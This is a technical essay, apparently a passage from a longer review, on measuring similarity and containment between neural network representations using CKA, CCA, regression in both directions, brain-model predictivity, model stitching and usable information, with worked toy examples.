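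Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, built a family of distances on this idea. Before rotating, their method can equalise the variances of a layer's directions, to a degree set by a parameter α. The variances are unchanged at α = 1 and become equal at α = 0. When α = 0, the distance does not change under any invertible linear map, and for layers of equal width the cosine of the distance is the mean canonical correlation.

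Williams and colleagues wanted true metrics, which satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two networks is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Two networks that are both close to a third must then be close to each other, which many clustering methods assume. Older scores can violate this inequality. When they used a regularised version of the CCA dissimilarity on image networks, about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs were involved in at least one violation.

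### Why these scores cannot show containment

A symmetric index cannot show which of two representations contains the other. CKA also cannot show whether either contains the other, as a small calculation demonstrates.

Suppose A has a independent directions of equal variance and B has b. They share s of these directions, and the rest are uncorrelated. In the second form of the CKA formula, only the shared directions contribute to the numerator, which is sλμ. The denominator is λ√a · μ√b. Therefore

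CKA(A, B) = s / √(ab)

F has four units, but after centring they always sum to zero, so a = 3. C has one direction, so b = 1, and F contains that direction, so s = 1. The score is 1/√3, or about 0.577.

In another example, photographs vary independently in five yes-or-no properties. Network G has one ±1 unit for each of species, coat length and posture. Network M has one for each of species, coat length, indoors versus outdoors, and day versus night. With a = 3, b = 4 and s = 2, the score is 2/√12, again 0.577. Yet G and M are incomparable, because G has no unit for day versus night and M has none for posture.

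| Index | Transformations it ignores | F and C (F strictly finer) | G and M (incomparable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, with squared Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation | Rotation, offset, uniform rescaling | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, offset, uniform rescaling | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Procrustes distance, unit norm | Rotation, offset, uniform rescaling | 0.919 | 0.919 |
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map, offset | 1 | 0.667 |

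The Procrustes distances are equal because ‖AᵀB‖\* also equals s/√(ab) when both matrices have unit norm. The distance is therefore √(2 − 1.155) in both cases.

High and low scores are no better than middling ones for telling whether one representation contains the other. Two representations with 100 directions each that share 99 have a CKA of 0.99, but neither contains the other. If a representation with 100 directions contains one with a single direction, their CKA is only 0.1.

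Mean CCA does separate the two pairs in the table, but it gives F and C a score of 1, the same as F compared with itself, so it doesn't distinguish a strictly finer representation from a coarser one. Kornblith and colleagues show that if one first equalises the variances within each representation, the mean of the squared canonical correlations is CKA multiplied by √(b/a), where b is now the larger dimension and a the smaller. For F and C this is 0.577 × √3 = 1. The eigenspace overlap score instead divides the sum of the squared correlations by the larger dimension, which gives F and C a score of 1/3. But two representations with three directions each that share only one would also score 1/3.

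The missing information is easy to recover only in simple examples. There, a mean CCA of 1 shows that the smaller representation is a linear function of the larger, so counting the directions in each supplies the rest. Similarly, anyone who knows a and b can multiply the CKA of F and C by √(ab) to get s = 1, which equals b. In real layers, however, the variances are very unequal, so CKA no longer gives s. For CCA, noise pulls the canonical correlations below 1, and too few inputs push them all up to 1.

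The indices share a deeper limitation because of the transformations they allow. Williams and colleagues admit only invertible transformations, so that fitting A to B is equivalent to fitting B to A. They reject linear regression as a distance because it lacks this symmetry. But if F is strictly finer than C, the map from F to C has no inverse, because it merges spaniels with terriers.

### Changes that move the scores without changing the concepts

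Three papers from 2026 examine what else affects these scores. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same for every input. They prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of such changes can alter the hidden activations only by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding new ones.

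The simplest change is to rescale a unit. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activations ten times larger without changing the network's output. Doing this to the breed unit of the pet network would lower that network's CKA with the species-only network from 0.707 to 0.01. The pet network would still draw the same distinctions and still be strictly finer.

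Theiss and colleagues measured the correlation between a network's matrix of dot products and a fixed reference matrix, as RSA does. Among networks that compute the same function, the range of possible correlations grows with the width of the hidden layer, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. When there are few test inputs relative to their dimensions, the correlation with any reference can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 100 test images, 4,949 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough.

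Adding units to a network can raise the correlation without changing the network's output, if the units are copied from the reference network, given outgoing weights of zero, and scaled up until they dominate. But the hidden layer may now draw distinctions that it lacked before, so it may really have become finer. Only rescaling and duplicating existing units are pure confounds for a comparison of concepts.

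The authors also found that, under certain conditions, all the networks that compute a given function with the smallest possible weights have the same matrix of dot products, whatever their width. The scores would then be meaningful for networks whose training leads to such weights.

A different confound comes from symmetries in the inputs. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) consider four neurons that encode directions on a ring. The neurons' preferred directions, to which they respond most strongly, are 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ does not stop a linear readout from reconstructing the direction perfectly. But for four test directions 90 degrees apart, the dot product between the responses to neighbouring directions is sin φ cos φ, which varies from 0 to 0.5.

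On those four test directions, the codes for φ = 0 and φ = 45 degrees have a linear CKA of only 0.82. The symmetry can also make a directional measure misleading. A linear map from the first code predicts the second perfectly, but a linear map from the second explains only two-thirds of the variance in the first, so the first looks strictly finer. It cannot be finer over the whole ring, because turning the second code by another 45 degrees produces the first again with its neurons renumbered. The apparent refinement comes from the choice of test inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also stress that the codes are equivalent only for tasks that respect the symmetry. A task that gives special importance to the vertical, for example, would not respect it.

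The third problem is sampling error. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance when both the inputs and the neurons are samples. The ordinary formula can be severely biased. For example, it gives two unrelated representations, each with 4,000 independent random units, a CKA of about 0.8 on 1,000 inputs, because with so many units, every input is almost equally far from every other in both representations. Corrected estimators reduce the bias but don't remove it. Klabunde and colleagues point to work that recommends one, especially when there are fewer inputs than units.

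Xiong and colleagues instead analyse the distance between the two matrices of dot products, without CKA's normalisation. The square of this distance does have an unbiased estimator. Its variance is at most a constant times d²ε + ε², where d is the distance and

ε = 1/N + 1/a + 1/b

for N inputs and a and b sampled neurons. The bound does not get worse for complicated inputs such as natural images. It also shows why extra inputs eventually stop helping. With 100 neurons from each system, ε stays above 0.02 however many images a researcher shows. The authors therefore advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal. In exchange for these properties, the distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, which CKA ignores.

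### What the indices do well

The indices are still useful for the questions that researchers designed them to answer. They require little computation and no training, and linear CKA doesn't even require a matrix decomposition. Raghu and colleagues could compare every layer at every stage of training with every layer of the finished network, which would have taken much more computation with methods that train an auxiliary network for each comparison. They found that layers near the input settle into their final form first.

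The indices also work well for grouping and ranking models. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same design but different initialisations and learning rates, and used PWCCA to sort them into five clusters. These clusters almost perfectly matched those that earlier work had found by measuring how robust each network was to the removal of its units. Williams and colleagues compared 2,000 image networks and could predict a network's test accuracy moderately well from its position among the others, even using only an early layer.

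CKA can also reveal a fault in a single network. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper, its accuracy fell, and CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. The accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the extra layers added nothing.

The indices also have theoretical support. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations limits how much linear readouts from the two networks can differ, on average over many tasks. This average difference also sets upper and lower bounds on the distance. A small distance therefore means that the two networks support similar linear readouts on most tasks. A large distance means that the readouts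 differ, but it doesn't show which network's readouts are better.

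## Linear predictability in each direction

Regression can measure the asymmetry that symmetric indices leave out. The researcher fits one linear map from A to B and another from B to A, scores each by R² on held-out inputs, and keeps both scores.

### Least squares and ridge regression

Ordinary least squares picks the matrix W that minimises ‖B − AW‖². When there are many more inputs than units, R² has a simple form. Let uᵢ be the patterns of A's principal components over the inputs, and let vⱼ be those of B's, with variances μⱼ. Then

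R²(A→B) = Σⱼ μⱼ Σᵢ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / Σⱼ μⱼ

The inner sum is the share of the variance in B's j-th component that a linear map can predict from A. CKA weights each term by the variances of both networks, but R²(A→B) uses only those of the target, B. Stretching one of A's directions therefore has no effect on R²(A→B), while stretching one of B's directions gives that direction more weight.

When a layer has more units than there are inputs, least squares often predicts new inputs badly. The usual alternative is ridge regression, which minimises ‖B − AW‖² + k‖W‖². The second term penalises large weights, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, use ridge regression to compare artificial data with recordings from monkeys, with k = 100 by default. They fit W on four-fifths of the data and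 test it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they have tested on every fifth.

For the representations F, with one unit per breed, and C, with one for dogs and one for cats, both scores are easy to work out by hand. Adding F's units in pairs gives C exactly, so R²(F→C) = 1. In the other direction, C shows only that a spaniel is a dog, and the best guess at F's activations is (½, ½, 0, 0). The true activations are (1, 0, 0, 0), so the squared error is 1/2. Guessing F's mean, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), would give a squared error of 3/4. The errors are the same for every breed, so

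R²(C→F) = 1 − (1/2)/(3/4) = 1/3

More generally, suppose A has a directions of equal variance, B has b, they share s, and the rest are uncorrelated. Then

R²(A→B) = s/b and R²(B→A) = s/a

CKA, here s/√(ab), is the geometric mean of the two. This is why the CKA score is the same for F and C as for G and M, which have three and four yes-or-no properties and share two of them.

| Pair | R², first to second | R², second to first | CKA |
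|---|---|---|---|
| F and C (F strictly finer) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.577 |
| G and M (incomparable) | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.577 |

Under the same rule, the ratio of the two scores is a/b, which does not depend on s, so a gap between the scores is weak evidence that one representation is finer than the other. For example, if a representation with 1,000 directions shares 50 of them with a representation of 100, it scores 0.5 as the source and 0.05 as the target. The gap is tenfold, yet the larger representation lacks half of the smaller one's directions. A is strictly finer than B only if R²(A→B) reaches 1, or whatever ceiling the noise allows, and R²(B→A) falls short of its own ceiling.

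### Predicting neurons from networks, and networks from neurons

Neuroscience has the fullest evidence on prediction in both directions. Researchers there have long judged image networks by how well their activations predict neurons' responses to the same pictures. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) traces the opposite mapping to decoding studies, which have predicted network features from brain activity since at least 2017.

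Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, tested models by predicting their units from neurons in the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that supports object recognition. Forward predictivity is the share of the neurons' variance that a model explains, and reverse predictivity is the share of the model units' variance that the neurons explain. Models with high forward predictivity, around 50%, often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When one monkey's neurons were used to predict another's, predictivity matched in both directions. Muzellec and Kar concluded that the asymmetry is a real mismatch between models and brains.

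They also sorted the model's units into "common" units, which the neurons predict well, and "unique" units, which they do not. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), a conference version of the work, used recordings from 288 sites in two macaques that were trained to discriminate between objects in 1,320 images. In four architectures, from AlexNet to a vision transformer, the best-predicted tenth of units was better than the worst-predicted tenth at predicting which images humans and macaques would find hard.

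Whether these models seem to have finer concepts than IT cortex depends partly on the ceiling used to judge the forward score. Against a ceiling of 100%, a score of 50% suggests that each side has something the other lacks. But 100% may be the wrong ceiling. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that researchers should compare a model's score with how well one brain predicts another. By that standard, models reach about 90% of the ceiling on common IT benchmarks, which would mean that they contain most of what the monkeys share, plus a good deal more.

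Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that two brains can compute the same thing in ways that no linear map connects. Some of what one brain fails to predict in another may therefore be real content, and a model could miss it and still reach that lower ceiling. So the evidence that the models have extra dimensions is stronger than the evidence that they have everything IT has.

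The talk abstract *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* reports that increasing a model's capacity, or optimising it for a single task, raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity. The rule for equal directions suggests how this can happen. Suppose a brain area has 100 directions, and a model grows from 100 directions, 40 of them shared with the brain area, to 200, with 50 shared. The forward score rises from 0.4 to 0.5 (50/100), and the reverse score falls from 0.4 to 0.25 (50/200). The abstract also reports that training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives can improve both scores.

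### Choosing the maps by what aligns two animals

All these scores assume that a linear map is appropriate. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes an empirical way to choose the type of map. Its inter-animal transform class is the smallest set of functions that maps responses between animals of one population as accurately as possible. A model should then pass the same test as an animal, with functions from that set mapping between its responses and an animal's in both directions.

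Thobani and colleagues first tried candidate mappings on a simulated population of copies of one image network, which differed only in random initialisation and training data order. The copies were close to linearly related before each layer's activation function, but after it, linear maps predicted the middle layers only moderately well. They therefore undid the activation function, applied a linear map, and reapplied the function. This was nearly as accurate as a seven-layer network trained on a million activation patterns.

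This result affects any comparison of two networks. If representations are measured after the activation function, two copies of the same design can appear incomparable under linear prediction, because the score in each direction is below 1. Measuring them before the activation function removes most of the problem.

Matching individual units did worst in recordings from 31 mice and in human brain scans. In the mouse recordings, an approximate version of the three-step map again beat linear regression. In the brain scans, where each measurement averages over many neurons, ridge regression did as well as any other method.

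Thobani and colleagues also found that the reverse direction can be more informative. They compared ordinary image networks with networks whose training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do. Predicting human brain responses from the networks barely separated them, but predicting the networks' responses from the brain separated them strongly and favoured those with a moderate amount of this spatial training. They attribute this to the forward score not penalising a model for spurious features.

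### Extra variance is not always extra concepts

Spurious features can produce a low reverse score even when a model has no finer concepts. Suppose we add three units to C that compute random functions of the pixels, each with as much variance as the dog-or-cat direction. The enlarged C predicts the original perfectly, but the original explains only a quarter of the variance in the enlarged version, which is a larger gap than the one between F and C. The enlarged C is strictly finer by the formal definition, but it has no finer concept of an animal.

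Real networks seem to contain a lot of variance of this uncertain kind. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) split the similarity structure of each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred in the other models. They then showed people the 64 images that scored highest on a dimension and asked what the images had in common. For 78% of the least widely shared dimensions, most raters found no common object, concept or look, compared with 4% of the most widely shared.

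The unshared dimensions nevertheless contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as the shared ones. They may represent concepts that people have no word for, so the ratings don't prove that they are meaningless. But a low reverse score could come largely from dimensions that nobody can interpret. Muzellec and Kar's behavioural comparison is a useful check, since units that help predict behaviour are less likely to be arbitrary.

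High forward scores do not require learned concepts either. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) found in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* that untrained networks predicted neural responses in V1, the first cortical stage of vision, almost as well as trained networks did. Training helped more in later visual areas.

A change of code can also produce a gap when the content is identical. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) gives an exact example. Let X be a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let

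P = (X, 0) and Q = (X, M(X² − 1))

P and Q determine each other, because both contain X and X determines everything else. A linear map predicts P from Q perfectly. In the other direction, X² − 1 has variance 2 and is uncorrelated with X, so R²(P→Q) = 1/(1 + 2M²). With M = 1 the two scores are 1 and 1/3, the same as for F and C. Q is therefore strictly finer than P when only linear maps are allowed, but not when maps can also square their inputs.

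### Few neurons, noise and penalties

The way researchers collect and fit the data can also create a gap between the two directions. Regression predicts each target unit separately, so recording only a random tenth of the target's units makes the average R² less precise but does not bias it, whereas recording only a tenth of the source's units removes information and lowers the score. When a scientist has every unit of a model but only a few hundred recording sites in a brain, only the brain-to-model score drops, which makes the brain look coarser than it is. A linear map from 288 sites can explain at most 288 directions of a layer that may have thousands.

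The monkey-to-monkey control does not settle this, because both monkeys have few recorded sites and so the scores in both directions drop about equally. Thobani and colleagues leave the effect of sampling on the brain-to-model direction to future work. The natural remedy is to draw as many units at random from the model as there are recorded neurons, use only those as the source, and average over many draws. Neither score will then reach 1, but the two will be comparable.

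Small samples also bias symmetric indices. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows that recording few neurons systematically lowers CCA and CKA. The weaker principal components of a small sample are mixtures of many true ones, so they no longer align with anything in the other system. Kang and colleagues can correct much of this bias by assuming that the variances follow a power law, but only for the components that the sample still resolves.

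Noise can also shift the gap in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has one unit for species, and nine recorded neurons each carry the same species signal plus independent noise of equal variance. The model explains half of each neuron's variance. Averaging the nine neurons cancels most of the noise, so together they explain 1/(1 + 1/9), or 90%, of the variance in the model's unit. The brain therefore looks finer than the model, even though its extra variance is only noise.

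Repeating each picture makes it possible to correct for this. Feather and colleagues divide the correlation between predicted and actual responses by

√(internal consistency × mapping consistency)

where internal consistency is how well the target's responses agree across repeats, and mapping consistency is how well the predictions agree. For the model-to-neuron direction these are 0.5 and 1, so the raw correlation of √0.5 becomes 1. For the neuron-to-model direction they are 1 and 0.9, and √0.9 also becomes 1. The corrected scores show correctly that the two are equivalent. Comparisons between two artificial networks rarely need this step, since a network normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same input.

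Ridge regression introduces a different bias, because its penalty makes the source's variances matter again. The penalty shrinks whatever W recovers through a source direction by the factor q/(q + k), where q is that direction's sum of squares over the inputs. For example, suppose two versions of the pet network carry the same two distinctions, with one unit for species and one for breed, and are compared on 1,000 photographs. The breed unit in the first version takes the values ±0.1, and all the other units take the values ±1. With a penalty of k = 100, the first version predicts the second with an R² of only 0.58, because q is only 10 for its breed unit. The second predicts the first with an R² of 0.99. Rescaling the source's directions to equal variance before fitting removes this gap, though with real data it also amplifies directions that are mostly noise.

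Even with a negligible penalty, the source's variances affect the score when inputs are scarce. Canatar and colleagues write the prediction error after p training inputs as

E(p) = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ(p), with eᵢ(p) proportional to 1/(pλᵢ + κ)²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the source's i-th component, wᵢ is the share of the target's variance along it, and κ depends on the penalty and on all the λᵢ together. In IT cortex, the formula closely matched the measured errors of 516 network layers (R² = 0.97). The error shrinks fastest along the source's largest components, so if two networks have the same content, the one whose useful directions have less variance will look like the poorer source until there are enough inputs. Plotting both scores against the number of inputs shows whether they have levelled off.

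### Changing the gap through the spectrum

The reverse score also depends on the target's spectrum, which is how its variance is distributed across its directions. Suppose A has 1,000 directions whose variances fall as i^(−α), where i is the rank, and B contains only the ten with the largest variance. For any α, A is strictly finer than B and R²(A→B) is 100%. But R²(B→A) rises from 8% when α = 0.5 to 39% when α = 1 and 78% when α = 1.5, because the 990 directions missing from B hold less of A's variance when the spectrum is steeper.

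In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) changed the spectrum of a real network during training. They trained ResNet-50 without labels on 100,000 ImageNet pictures and added a penalty that pushed α in one late layer towards a chosen value. They then compared that layer with the recorded responses of 168 sites in macaque IT cortex to 3,200 images.

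In the networks with the steepest spectra, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%, and the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores rose from about 20% to 31%. At the same time, the layer's effective dimension fell. Effective dimension is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals the number of directions when all have the same variance.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain reflects better agreement with the brain. Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in forward predictivity as modest, but a harmonic mean of 31% and a reverse score of 29% imply a forward score of about 33%, down from well over 40% according to the rounded baseline figures. The network therefore explained less of the neurons' activity than before, even though the reverse score rose. Losing distinctions, or merely shrinking them, would raise the reverse score even if the network captured nothing more about the brain's activity.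 In the steepest group, the reverse score even exceeded the forward score among the 20% of units that the neurons predicted best, at 45% against 37%.

Factors other than the spectrum also affected predictivity. Forward predictivity depended more on the strength of the penalty than on the α it produced, and penalised networks with roughly the same α as the baseline had lower reverse predictivity. The experiment covers only one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings, but it shows that training can change the gap substantially. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of how much finer one representation is than the other.

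### Scoring one direction at a time

An average R² can also hide a missing concept. Suppose B has 100 directions of equal variance, one for each of 100 concepts, and A recovers 99 of them perfectly but misses the other. R²(A→B) is 0.99, even though A lacks one concept entirely and so is not finer than B. A source that recovers all 100 directions, with 1% of the variance in each unexplained, also scores 0.99, but it comes close to containing B.

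A missing concept can lower R² even less if the network represents it weakly. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network trained to report two features of its input, an easy one that is linear in the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. It reported both without error on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A source that lacked the hard feature would lose only about 0.05 in R². *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests that brains may have the same bias. If so, the most interesting signals could be in the low-variance components, to which regression gives little weight.

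Cloos and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until it scored highly against neural recordings. One dataset came from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. For some values of k, the adjusted data predicted held-out recordings with an R² near 1, yet a decoder could not read the task variables from the adjusted data as well as from the real neurons.

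Cloos and colleagues therefore also compute R² separately for each principal component of the target:

R²ⱼ = 1 − ‖(B − AW)dⱼ‖² / ‖Bdⱼ‖²

where dⱼ is the direction of the j-th component in B's activation space. In the example of 100 concepts, if each component corresponds to one concept, 99 components score 1 and the last scores 0. Scoring each unit separately, as Muzellec and Kar do, follows the same idea.

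However, the missing concept may not line up with any single unit or principal component. If the missing direction is an equal mixture of ten components with the same variance, each of the ten has an R² of 0.9 and none looks absent. One can instead search for the direction of B that A predicts worst. Its R² is the smallest squared canonical correlation between A and B, or zero if B has more independent directions than A. For a linear observer, A is finer than B exactly when this R² is 1.

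This worst-case score ignores variance, so with real data it will usually pick a low-variance direction that is mostly noise. The researcher has to discard directions that don't reproduce across repeats, or set a minimum variance, and report the choice. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) compares brain responses direction by direction. After rotating one person's responses to fit another's, it detects shared variance across many ranks of components, and variance specific to each person emerges only gradually. Matching the two brains by anatomy alone reveals about ten shared dimensions.

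## Model stitching and usable information

A linear prediction score gives weight to every direction in which the target varies, even those the target network never uses. Model stitching instead tests usefulness by feeding one network's activations into the later layers of another and measuring how well the combined network performs.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced model stitching for image networks. They pointed out that if a representation is invertible, a map exists from it to any other representation. The existence of a map therefore shows little unless the map is simple.

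### How stitching works

To stitch network A into network B, a researcher follows four steps:

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer, and keep the early layers of A (the sender) and the later layers of B (the receiver).
2. Freeze both parts and place a small trainable map s between them.
3. Train s on a task, usually the one B was trained on.
4. Compare the combined network with the original B on held-out inputs.

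Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the result of the last step the stitching penalty:

penalty(A→B) = minₛ L(B_late ∘ s ∘ A_early) − L(B)

Here L is the loss or error rate, and ∘ means that each part acts on the output of the part to its right. If the penalty is zero or negative, B's later layers work at least as well with A's early layers as with B's own. In convolutional networks, s is usually a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image.

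Lenc and Vedaldi stitched other networks into AlexNet, an image classifier with an error of 43% on ImageNet. Without a trained map between the networks, the error was above 99%. With one, AlexNet's first convolutional layer was fully replaceable, even by the first layer of a network trained on photographs of scenes. When they replaced all five convolutional layers, the error rose to 50% using another network trained on ImageNet and to 65% using the scene network. The early layers seem to be generic, while the later ones depend more on the task.

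The penalty from A to B can differ from the penalty from B to A, and Bansal and colleagues used this to compare better and worse networks. Stitching a wide network into a narrower one improved the narrow network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but the reverse did not help the wide network. CKA between the narrowest and widest networks was 0.7 to 0.9, which shows that their representations differ but not in which direction.

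They also trained a network only to separate animals from objects and stitched it into a network trained on all ten classes. The first half of the two-class network's layers worked as well as the ten-class network's own, so training on coarse labels had not made the early layers noticeably coarser.

### What a successful stitch shows

A successful stitch from A into B shows only that A contains the information B's later layers need for the task. Suppose network F has one unit per breed and its later layers output the breed, while network C has one unit for dogs and one for cats and its later layers output the species. Stitching F into C works perfectly, but stitching C into F gives the right breed only half the time. If both networks' later layers output only the species, stitching succeeds in both directions even though F is still strictly finer than C, because neither network's later layers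 use the breed distinctions.

Ignoring unused content can also be an advantage. Bansal and colleagues consider adding 1,000 units of random noise to a representation. The noise lowers the representation's CKA with the original but does not affect stitching, because the stitching map can discard it.

The same tolerance can make very different layers look interchangeable. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) found that late layers of small image networks could replace much earlier layers of other networks while accuracy stayed high. The researchers suggest that the trained maps produce activations that differ from those the receiver normally gets but lead to similar results.

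In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. They trained one network to classify by colour and another by shape. On images where each digit had its own background colour, the colour network could be stitched into the shape network at every layer they tried, and the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone.

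The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a new sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on greyscale digits, using only the patches to train and test the map. Accuracy was 100%, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits. Ten clusters of random vectors, with no sender, also stitched successfully into a digit network. Stitching works in these cases because the map only has to send ten separable clusters to ten places where the receiver outputs different digits.

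These results are consistent with the basic claim about stitching, because when colour and digit always go together, colour contains everything needed to name the digit. It would be a mistake to conclude that the colour network also represents shape, or that the match would hold on images where colour and digit vary separately.

The map's training target affects how strict the test is. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) compares several targets. Training the map on the correct labels or the receiver's usual outputs can make the test too lenient, for the reasons above. Training it to reproduce the receiver's activations, as linear regression does, can make the test too strict, because this penalises errors in directions that the later layers ignore.

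Their remedy is to train the map on artificial images instead of real ones. For each real image, they use Nanda and colleagues' search method to make an artificial one that the sender represents almost identically. They train the map to predict the receiver's own response to each artificial image, then test it on the real images. If the receiver responds differently to an artificial image and its real counterpart, the map learns the wrong response for the real image and performs worse on the test.

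This modified stitch tests almost directly whether the sender is finer than the receiver, since it fails when the receiver separates inputs that the sender merges. Athanasiadis and colleagues report that it detects differences that ordinary stitching had missed between networks that rely on different cues. By this measure, networks trained to resist misleading changes to images are also less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies suggested.

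### Usable information

Stitching restricts both the map and the layers that read its output. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a general way to measure information under such restrictions. They start with a predictive family V, the set of functions an observer may use. Each function f takes an input x and returns a probability distribution f[x] over the possible values of a target Y. The uncertainty that remains for this observer is

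H_V(Y|X) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

This is the lowest average prediction loss, in bits, that any function in V can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer has no input. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The family V must allow the observer to ignore the input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, which is symmetric. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information equals the linear R² multiplied by the target's total variance, up to a constant factor that depends on the units.

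With a restricted family of predictors, usable information generally depends on direction, and computation can create it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but an observer who cannot break the code can use almost none of it. Decryption makes that information usable without adding any. Deep layers can likewise make information about a photograph's category usable.

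To compare two representations, one also needs to know what each adds to the other. The conditional form measures this:

I_V(A→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|A,B)

For a given task and family, A is finer than B if I_V(B→Y|A) = 0, because B then adds no usable information about Y beyond what A provides. A is strictly finer if I_V(A→Y|B) is also above zero.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) estimates this quantity with two probes. One reads both representations, joined, and the other reads only B, with zeros in place of A. The second probe's loss on held-out data minus the first's is the estimate of what A adds to B. Subtracting the score of a probe on B from that of a probe on A would not give the same answer. For example, if A contained only the information that B lacks, a probe on A might score lower than a probe on B even though A adds a great deal to B.

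Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information about parts of speech two layers of the language model ELMo contain. Subtracting the word embeddings' score from each layer's score gave a gain of 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional scores, which measure what each layer adds to the word embeddings, were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss in the second layer was therefore information that the word embeddings already supplied.

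### Two bits and their product

A small example shows how much the choice of family matters. Let u and v be independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let

A = (u, v) and B = uv

A determines B, but B determines only whether u and v are equal. A is therefore strictly finer than B under the exact definition, with H(B|A) = 0 and H(A|B) = 1 bit.

A linear observer cannot detect this. The product is uncorrelated with both u and v, so the best linear prediction of B from A is B's mean, and R²(A→B) = 0. B is also uninformative about u and v taken separately, so R²(B→A) = 0. A and B therefore look incomparable, and even unrelated.

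A small non-linear map recovers B exactly:

B = |u + v| − 1

A network with two ReLU hidden units can compute this, using one unit for the positive part of u + v and the other for the negative part, so R²(A→B) rises from 0 to 1. No map can improve the prediction in the other direction, because u and v are each still equally likely to be 1 or −1 whatever the value of B. With this larger family of maps, A is strictly finer than B.

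Enlarging the family can also make two representations equivalent when one was strictly finer before. Let T = (u, v, uv), which is A with the product added as a third unit. A linear observer can recover A from T but can explain only two of T's three units from A, so T is strictly finer than A for this observer. A network with four hidden units can compute the product and copy u and v, so T and A are equivalent for that observer.

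| Prediction | R², linear maps | R², networks with four hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 |
| T to A | 1 | 1 |
| A to T | 0.667 | 1 |

### How stitching relates to information

Almudévar and Ortega connect stitching with these definitions. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations, Y the task, and h₂ the later layers that normally read Z₂. They call a stitch perfect if feeding Z₁ through the map gives the same loss as feeding h₂ its usual input. Their central proposition is that, if h₂ makes the best possible use of Z₂ and the stitching map can be any function, then Z₁ stitches perfectly into Z₂ exactly when Z₁ contains all of Z₂'s information about the task:

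I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = 0

The step from information to stitching is sound. If Z₂ adds nothing to Z₁, we can sample Z₂ from its distribution given Z₁ and feed the sample to h₂. On average, h₂ does as well with the sample as with the real Z₂, so it does at least as well with the best fixed choice for each value of Z₁.

The reverse step needs an extra condition. A perfect stitch shows that H(Y|Z₁) is no greater than H(Y|Z₂), so Z₁ contains at least as much information about the task, but it could be different information. Suppose one network identifies dogs and cats from their ears and another from their tails. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent within each species. Either network stitches perfectly into the other, with a loss of 0.47 bits. An observer who reads both has a loss of 0.26 bits, so each network adds 0.21 bits to the other.

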